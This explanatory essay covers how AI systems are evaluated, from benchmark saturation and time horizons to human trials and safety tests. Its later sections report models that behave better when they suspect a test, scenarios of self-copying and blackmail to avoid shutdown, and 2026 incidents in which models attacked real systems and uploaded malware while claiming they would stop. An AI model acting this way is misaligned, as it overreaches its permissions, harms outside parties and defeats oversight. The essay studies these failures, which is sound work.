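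S is close to 0 when the top models are clearly different and close to 1 when nobody can tell them apart. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%. On a test with 10,000 questions, S is 0.41, which the researchers call moderate saturation. With 400 questions, the same scores give a high S of 0.84, because chance could more easily explain the gap.

They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high. The count depends heavily on their method, which treated each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. A four-point gap on 10,000 independent questions would ordinarily be far too large to be chance, but this method counts those questions as only 100. With the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order,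 but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index is also high when the top models all have similarly low scores, so some of the 29 may be too hard or badly built rather than too easy.

Several common safeguards seemed to make little difference.

| Feature | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | 4 private, 56 public | No clear difference |
| Open-ended answers | 31 open-ended, 28 closed-ended | No clear difference |
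| Questions not built from a template | 46 without, 14 with | No clear difference |
| More than one language | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Less saturated, but also 16 months younger on average |
| Questions chosen by experts | Expert-curated and others | Less saturated at similar ages |

The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and size. Saturation affected 42.9% of benchmarks from the past two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, although chance alone could explain that difference. Larger tests were less saturated, but partly because the saturation formula gives them a smaller uncertainty.

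Four private benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. But secrecy makes questions harder to memorise without making them harder to solve, and the leading models saturated ARC-AGI-3 within about eight months even though most of its games were private.

As Akhtar and colleagues point out, saturation can be good news. If a test of drug doses is valid and five models all get nearly everything right, the hospital can choose the cheapest. Saturation is a bigger problem when the test measures a dangerous ability. If a model passes every hacking test, the developer can't tell whether it is slightly or vastly better at hacking than the last one.

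### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR introduced another way to measure progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and runs the model six times on each task. It then fits a curve to the results:

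P = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task, t is the time a human takes to do it, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. P is 50% when t equals h.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long a person would take, and the model usually finishes much faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The human times are also closer to those of a new employee than of someone who knows the project.

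The method works only if the model fails often enough to show where its success rate drops to half. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* illustrates this with a different set of short-answer tasks, which Astra had to do without writing out its reasoning. Astra had nearly solved ten of the benchmarks, and the curve put its horizon at 150 minutes. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes.

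METR's tasks were becoming too easy by early 2026. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February progress report. In March, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, described the set as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

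Adding tasks can also change the estimates for models that METR has already tested. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

On 20 November, METR published a larger revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

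The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a 2026 reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92. Accounting for people who attempted a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

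Equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal improvements either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, for 26 AI systems tested on 228 tasks, the tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does, so a score can show which of two models is better but not by how much.

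The tests will be hard to extend to longer tasks. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, so a 40-hour horizon would reach 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Timing three experts on each of 20 such tasks would take 600 working weeks. Evaluators will probably have to estimate more of the human completion times instead of measuring them, which will make the results less certain.

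### Work that is hard to mark

Longer tasks don't solve the problem if a computer can check all their answers. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic marking biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its finding that AI progress has sped up. The measures that showed this mostly tested programming and mathematics, where companies can easily train models against checkable answers.

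METR's November update included judgment tasks meant to fill this gap. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are signs of progress. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, a task on which every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But the update included few of these tasks, so they are a poor basis for predicting how quickly models will improve at such work.

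When few suitable tests exist, evaluators have to rely on other evidence. In its summary of Claude Mythos 5.2's evaluation (2026), METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, along with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. People inside a company may know about abilities that no test covers, but the company has an interest in the result.

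### Whether general tests cover more

An open-ended test, such as an imitation game or Ng's several days of varied work, might reveal dangers that a list leaves out. But people don't always use this freedom well, as the small talk in Jones and Bergen's experiments showed.

Covering more topics also leaves fewer trials for each one. If testers spread 1,000 trials evenly over 100 topics, each topic gets only ten. They may find a common failure in an unexpected place, but they will usually miss a rare one.

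A general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can still distinguish between models after some of its benchmarks saturate, but only if harder ones keep being added. It can also hide a weakness in a particular area. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

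AGI scores usually leave out propensities and safety. None of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten components tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests or stays within its permissions. The closest is memory retrieval, where a model loses points for making things up. A model could score 100% and still help someone make a poison. A scale of ability doesn't have to test for safety, but a high score on it shouldn't be taken as evidence that a model is safe.

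### What the remedies can reach

In open-ended red-teaming, skilled testers try to make a model do something harmful, without working from a fixed list. Barnett and Thiergart want outside auditors to have the same access as the developer, including the best harnesses and versions of the model without safety training. They suggest that the auditors test the model first, then the developer tests it, and then the auditors review the developer's tests and follow up on them. Open-ended red-teaming can uncover dangers that nobody listed, but only if a tester thinks of them or stumbles on them. Because red-teamers look for failures, the number they find is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter one.

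Hidden questions protect a test against memorisation. Akhtar and colleagues recommend rotating them, refreshing the test regularly, and deciding in advance when to revise or retire it. Refreshing also helps with saturation if the new questions are harder. Hiding or refreshing questions helps much less with unlisted dangers, because the questions still depend on what their writers think to ask.

Incident reports can reveal failures that are too rare for tests to catch, because real use supplies many more trials. A failure that happens once in a million uses would almost certainly not appear in 1,000 tests, but it would happen about ten times a day with 10 million daily uses. If people reported 1% of these failures, the developer would hear of one about every ten days. Many would still go unnoticed, since a patient who takes the wrong dose may blame the illness. The developer may also never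 hear about failures in downloaded copies of the model.

Reports also arrive after the harm, which is too late if a single failure could be catastrophic. For these dangers, Barnett and Thiergart recommend conservative limits that would halt development well before tests show a model to be dangerous. The margin is meant to allow for what the tests missed, but nobody can measure how much they missed, so someone has to judge how large the margin should be.

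## Whether test scores predict results in real use

AGI scores and targeted evaluations usually measure an AI system working alone. But whether a medical model helps a patient also depends on which symptoms the patient mentions, whether they believe the answer and what they do next. A broader, harder or more valid test of either kind would still not measure these factors. If these factors matter more than the model's ability, researchers who argue about general and specific tests are overlooking the main influence on whether the model helps.

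José Hernández-Orallo, who helped develop the ADeLe scales, and six colleagues make this case in "The next Turing tests" (*Science*, August 2026). Most of them organised or spoke at the Cambridge meeting of October 2025, according to King's E-Lab's *The Next Turing Tests* (2025). They propose judging AI from three standpoints, which the University of Cambridge describes as diversity, partnership and systemicity.

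Diversity means asking whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, instead of how close it is to human-level intelligence. Partnership means asking whether people can do more with the AI than without it, and whether they lose skills or come to rely on it too much. Systemicity means asking how the AI affects people other than its user. For example, a chatbot could get one patient an earlier appointment, but if everybody used it, the queue would be just as long.

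These standpoints are a guide to what evaluators should measure, but they will be difficult to turn into tests. "Beneficial to society" is at least as hard to define as "intelligent", and people will disagree about whose benefit counts. King's E-Lab gives a more concrete list from the Cambridge meeting. It includes recording users' well-being and safety incidents in the field and reporting how much energy a system uses for each capability.

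### Adding people to the test

Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the *Science* article, had proposed a similar scheme three years earlier in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). It divided safety evaluation into three layers: the system, the people using it and the society around them. For misinformation, for example, evaluators at the first layer measure how often a model makes false statements. At the second, they study whether people believe those statements, which may depend on whether the app labels them as AI-generated. At the third, they look for wider effects, such as a loss of trust in the news.

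The scheme draws on safety engineering. Engineers used to assess a system by checking how each part could fail, which worked for fixed industrial processes. This works less well when people and software interact freely, because an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers intended. For instance, a chatbot could give correct advice about a drug, but a patient could misread it and take a double dose.

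When Weidinger and colleagues collected existing safety evaluations in October 2023, they found few at the second and third layers. The gap seems to have persisted, since only four of the papers in Burden and colleagues' 2025 survey measured real-world impact.

In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), Jan Kulveit and three colleagues want evaluators to measure how much better a person does with an AI than without it. Their measures include the quality and speed of the work, whether the person learns anything, and whether they trust the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They also worry that contests between AI and people encourage developers to build replacements for workers.

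They cite research showing that the most accurate AI is sometimes a worse partner. Suppose one medical model is right 90% of the time, but its mistakes look just like its correct answers. A doctor who can't tell them apart accepts them all, so the team is also right 90% of the time. A second model is wrong about every child and right about every adult, and children are 20% of the patients. If the doctor takes over the children's cases and gets 95% of them right, the team's accuracy is

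80% + 20% × 95% = 99%.

The second model would lose to the first on a benchmark, with 80% against 90%, but the hospital should prefer it.

Kulveit and colleagues want to keep tests of AI on its own, and accept that a driverless car needs them. They also point out that tests for dangerous capabilities often already treat a person and a model as a team, because the danger is what an attacker could do with the model's help.

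### Medical advice from a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest experiments on whether a model's knowledge reaches its users. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in medical situations, such as having a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the ten cases and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

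The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave each model the full text of the cases to see how it did alone.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right action when given the full case |
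|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without an assigned model chose the right action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 76% higher.

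On their own, the models would have named a relevant condition in about 95 of every 100 cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in only about 69. Participants then included one in their answers in at most 34, so the larger loss came between the conversation and the answer.

Part of the first loss came from users leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began with incomplete information, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. The models made mistakes too. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

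The second loss occurred because participants couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Bean, Payne and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They took medical exam questions on the same topics as the cases and compared each model's exam score with how its users did on each case. The exam score was higher in 26 of the 30 comparisons, and the two were largely uncorrelated. They also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients did better than the human participants and varied less, and the two groups' results were only weakly correlated.

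This is good evidence that exam scores don't predict which cases will go badly. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model with a better exam score would help people more, because three models are too few to show a trend. The models also date from 2024, and a newer one that asks about missing symptoms might avoid much of the first loss, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. The problem with exams will probably last longer, because an exam question supplies all the relevant facts and never tests whether a model can get them from a worried person.

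Doctors don't always use AI well either. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than the radiologists did either way. A hospital could let the AI read some X-rays by itself, but a chatbot that advises the public always depends on the patient, who has to describe the symptoms and decide whether to go to hospital.

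### Programmers who felt faster

Companies often justify buying AI coding tools by their benchmark scores. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of how much these tools help experienced programmers. The 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

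The measure was the change in average time:

S = (time with AI allowed / time without AI) − 1

A value of −0.5 would mean tasks took half as long when the programmers could use AI. The measured value was +0.19, so a task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. The table compares this with what people expected and with the results of METR's second trial, which began in August 2025.

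| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

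AI slowed the programmers down, but afterward they still thought it had saved them time. A company that judges a tool by asking staff whether they like it could make the same mistake.

In earlier laboratory experiments, programmers finished coding tasks 21% and 56% faster with AI. In one of those experiments, they built a very basic web server, a task that probably appeared many times in the models' training data. The projects in METR's trial had an average of 1.1 million lines of code, and another programmer usually had to approve each change. A benchmark that only checks whether code runs would miss much of the work needed to get a change approved. Becker and colleagues stress that the result doesn't show that AI is useless to programmers elsewhere, and a beginner on a small project might have gained a lot.

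The second trial included 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Its estimates suggest that AI had begun to save time, but the ranges for both estimates include zero. METR (2026) considers the results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

A trial can miss a real benefit if participants leave out the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 15% of the total time. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, researchers will find no saving.

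METR thinks its second trial probably understated the benefit of AI to programmers. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part, and it struggled to measure working time when programmers ran several AI agents at once. The second trial covered more than three times as many tasks as the first, but it is weaker evidence about 2026 than the first is about early 2025.

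### Open-ended research

Many tests of whether AI can do AI research give an agent a number to improve, such as the speed at which a small model trains. Researchers also have to choose what to study and recognise when an idea isn't working. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested these skills using the main questions from two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each question. People who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's work.

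One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles a model's training data. The reviewers gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and the reviewers thought their first ideas were reasonable. But they gave up on those ideas after small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that such a detector couldn't work, a conclusion one reviewer called "a huge leap".

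The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, but its paper had many of the same weaknesses.

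The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents' built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance either, which makes bias a less likely explanation, though that reviewer might reject every paper. The experiment required a paper, so an agent couldn't just report that it had failed to find an answer. Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions, so they have good evidence about how these agents went wrong but can't estimate how often agents would succeed across AI research. They disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

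Kirgis and colleagues contrast this result with an earlier experiment of theirs, in which a similar agent built and released an iPhone app by itself. They suggest that some open-ended research is harder for agents than engineering, or than research with results that are easy to verify. AI has also done much better at mathematics, perhaps because a computer can easily check each step of a proof, while testing an idea about training may require an expensive experiment.

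Agents that can't finish a research project may still speed one up. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, explain the limits of this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If AI makes a share f of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

If engineering takes up 60% of a project and AI does it 100 times faster, the whole project goes about 2.5 times faster. A benchmark that covers only engineering could show the hundredfold gain, but a research manager would see only the 2.5-fold one. That gain would still be very valuable, and it would grow if AI took over more of the remaining 40%.

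### Persuasion and voting advice

A short test can also be a poor predictor of how a chatbot affects people who use it for months. Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeated exposure made content more persuasive, but only up to a point. A test of one conversation could therefore underestimate how much a chatbot changes its users' opinions. It could also overestimate the effect if evaluators tell the model to argue as hard as it can about a subject that might rarely come up in ordinary use.

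Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2023 that effects too small to notice in one person can matter across a society. Suppose a biased chatbot moved its users' support for a policy by one percentage point. A trial with a few hundred people would probably miss the change, but the same change among tens of millions of users might decide a close vote.

A test can be misleading if evaluators use a different version of a product from the one the public uses. Suppose they want to know how often a chatbot gives wrong answers about how to vote, and they test it through its developer interface, which programmers use to send requests directly to a model. If the public website adds web search or extra safeguards, voters may get wrong answers more or less often than evaluators did in the test.

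Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing the public product, and they should record the date because the company may update the product. If they use the developer interface, which makes it easier to ask thousands of questions under the same conditions, they should repeat a sample of the questions on the public product and report any difference. Neither test would measure how many voters believe a wrong answer or miss a deadline because of it.

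### The limits of field trials

One argument for relying on benchmarks is that trials with real users are too slow for a technology that changes every few months. *Nature Medicine* received the paper on medical advice in May 2025 and published it in February 2026, when the models it tested were well behind the best available. METR reported its second programming trial the same month and already believed that the trial's figures understated what AI could do.

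Trials are also expensive. The programmers in METR's first trial worked for about 490 hours, based on the 143 hours of screen recordings that METR's researchers watched, which were 29% of the total. At $150 an hour, the programmers' pay alone would have been about $74,000. The range of plausible results was still 37 points wide, and halving it would take roughly four times as many tasks, which would raise the pay to about $300,000. By contrast, a developer can run many benchmarks overnight and repeat them for every new version.

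The results may not transfer to other users either. A hospital can't learn from METR's first trial whether AI will help its own programmers, and it may not be able to afford a trial for every department. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), Weidinger, Raji and colleagues criticise standard benchmarks for their weak validity, but also accept that case-by-case evaluations rarely scale.

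Evaluators can't run field trials for catastrophic harms, because that would mean giving a model to terrorists and seeing whether it helped them carry out attacks. Uplift trials with harmless stand-in tasks are a partial substitute, but volunteers don't have a terrorist's motives or months to keep trying. Evaluators therefore have to rely more on tests of the model alone for the most serious dangers.

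Effects on a whole economy are also hard to test in advance, because they depend on many organisations adapting at once. In *Imitation and Intelligence*, Forward reports the economist Diane Coyle's view that AI is in a "productivity J-curve", with many individuals using it while gains for organisations lag behind. A successful trial with individual workers could therefore overestimate what their employer will gain in the first year.

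### Where benchmarks predict use

Benchmarks best predict performance on work that resembles them, where the model receives all the information it needs, works mostly alone and produces something a computer can check. Much programming is like this. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) compares METR's time horizons with what was happening in AI companies. The length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. Over the same period, AI took over much of the coding in AI research, and increasingly wrote tests and checked code as well.

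Anyone who inferred from rising coding scores that AI would do more and more of the coding was right. But the scores did not indicate that experienced programmers would be slower with AI in early 2025, and two trends that rise together don't prove that one predicts the other. The research experiment also suggests that coding scores can help predict results in real use. High scores would have suggested that the agents could do the engineering, whereas nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck in endless technical errors. Kapoor and Narayanan add that companies have used agents productively to make AI systems more efficient, another task whose results are easy to measure.

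A low score can be useful even when a high one isn't. The models in the medical trial chose the right action in only 56.3% of cases when they had the full details and no patient was involved. This test was quick and cheap, and its result alone would have been a good reason not to release those models as medical advisers. The models' success at naming conditions was much less informative because it didn't show whether patients would benefit.

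Kulveit and colleagues would use both kinds of evidence, in three stages. Developers would screen models with benchmarks, then test them with simulated users, and keep trials with real people for systems close to release. The second stage is the least certain, since simulated patients were poor predictors of real ones in the medical trial. A hospital could skip it and run a small trial. It might give the model to a random half of its doctors for a month, then compare the two groups on how long their discharge letters took and how many errors other staff found in them. The result would apply only to that hospital and that version of the model, which are the ones the hospital has to decide about.

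## Whether safety tests show how models behave outside them

A hospital could learn from a month's trial how well a model drafts letters, but it would learn much less about whether the model ever opens records it isn't permitted to read. The claim that a model stays within its permissions applies to every situation it will meet, including those that never came up in the trial.

Safety properties are harder to test than capabilities. A learner driver who parks in a tight space has shown that they can do it, but keeping to the speed limit with an examiner in the car shows much less about how they'll drive alone. Good behaviour in a test is evidence of how a model tends to behave only if the test resembles the situations that matter and the model doesn't treat it as a special case.

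### Asking a model what it would do

The easiest safety test to run describes a situation and asks the model how it would act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give an example from the TrustLLM benchmark in which the model is a babysitter and has to choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. They count ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI as questionnaires too. They object to using the answers to infer how an agent, a model whose harness lets it act through tools, will behave, but not to using such tests to find out whether a model can predict people's moral judgments.

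Using a model's answers in a safety test to predict its behaviour elsewhere assumes that the answers match what the model does when a harness lets it act as an agent, and that its behaviour in some situations carries over to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first assumption. They argue that a model answering questions and an agent at work differ in what inputs they receive, what actions they can take, how they interact with their surroundings and how they process information.

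In one example, an AI company is about to replace a model it uses internally. The questionnaire version states that the model will be retired tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. A real agent would receive a stream of messages about lunch plans, a fire safety policy and gossip about a rival's product, along with one cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to work out that the email concerned it, and nobody would give it a yes-or-no question about what to do.

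Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and accept that only experiments can settle whether answers match behaviour. Anthropic has since reported some evidence for their side. In September 2026 it said that Claude Fable 5 had described price fixing as unethical, then found excuses for it in a simulated business. Its researchers also studied an unreleased model that had attacked real computer systems during a test. They replayed parts of the record and asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 replies it said no, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. The replies weren't strictly false, since the model claimed that its own situation was different, but a questionnaire that recorded only its answers would still have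 given it a score of 75%.

### Calculating a tendency

Another problem is how to turn a set of choices into a measurement. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a formula in which a system is most likely to succeed when its tendency falls within a middle band. They illustrate the problem with a system that prefers red and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

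A simple count of wrong choices would therefore depend on which pots the testers used. The same system could look badly biased on a test full of $101 pots and fair on a test full of $200 pots. To avoid this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the band of acceptable tendencies for each question, on a scale from −3 to +3 with a written description of each level. They then looked for the strength of tendency, θ, that makes the observed answers most likely, which is the value that maximises

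ℓ(θ) = Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ(θ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ(θ))].

Here yᵢ is 1 if the system got question i right and 0 if not, and pᵢ(θ) is the chance of success given by their formula. A system that fails with the $101 pot and succeeds with the $200 pot is estimated to have a mild preference for red. Because the estimate takes the questions into account, it is more likely to hold for new ones, and the researchers' success on held-out tasks suggests that it does.

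The method improves the calculation but does not test the first of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's assumptions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise tests that ask "what would you do", but their own questions are multiple choice with three options. Red and blue pots are also an easy case, because a model has little reason to think anyone cares which it prefers, whereas a sudden opportunity to blackmail an engineer looks much more like a test.

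### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic has used three invented scenarios that tempt a model to commit serious wrongdoing, such as framing someone for financial crimes. In the October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic chose not to publish the full results. The model had clearly stated in all three scenarios that it thought it was in a test. Anthropic expected that it had often recognised the test without saying so, and did not trust the results to represent similar real situations.

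Evaluation awareness can bias a score in a way that more testing won't fix. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate will be

0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 5% = 1%.

Running the test ten times as often would only make evaluators more confident in the 1% figure. The rule of three doesn't help either, since it assumes that the tests resemble real use. Evaluators also can't correct the figure by counting how often a model mentions being tested, because models sometimes recognize a test without saying so.

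According to Upstox, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 found that the model reasoned about whether it was in training or evaluation and changed its behaviour accordingly. Anthropic called this a "moderate effect" on actions related to alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend), with the model generally more compliant when it suspected a test. Anthropic did not think this was hiding important problems, because it had improved its tests and could also draw on the model's behaviour in pilot deployments and on interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations.

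Pilot deployments are a good way to check a model's everyday conduct because the work is real. They are less useful for checking how it would behave in the extreme situations that the invented scenarios represent, since those may never arise in a pilot.

### Training on the test

A developer can also weaken a safety test by training a model on examples that resemble it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using scenarios like those Haiku 4.5 had recognised. In each, the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases. The researchers tried several kinds of further training.

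| Further training | Unethical choices in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of declining similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss ethics and values | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on near-copies of the test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models trained this way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this kind of training.

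The advice examples worked with about 1/28 as much text as the larger set of near-copies, although they put the user in the dilemma instead of the model. The resulting model also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader audit. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. As the last step in preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, unethical choices rose to 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

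These results complicate the case against questionnaires. The advice examples contained only conversation, yet they changed what the model did when it could use tools, so a model's words and actions are at least partly related. But Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem to safety training that consisted mostly of chat, which had been enough for chatbots but not for agents, much as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would expect.

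The separate audits are still tests, and most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the blackmail scenarios doesn't guarantee safety. They also acknowledge that Anthropic's audits can't rule out situations where Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a second disclosure, on 30 July, that Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems. In both cases, the models were supposed to be undergoing tests.

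Anthropic eventually found four such incidents, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public store that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target.

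Anthropic first explained that the models had believed everything was simulated, but later decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment it committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned its original route only when it was told explicitly that the system was on the public internet. Knowing whether a model thinks it is in a test is therefore not enough to predict what it will do.

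Earlier tests had revealed this tendency but not how severe it could be. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, was willing to take misaligned actions to complete its work. Anthropic's system cards had also described milder cases of the same recklessness. But the company says its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the rules and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

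Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on exercises that included impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The other lacked this practice and did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable, and now considers leaving out the practice a mistake. The tests had correctly favoured the first version, but they were too imprecise to outweigh the employees' preference.

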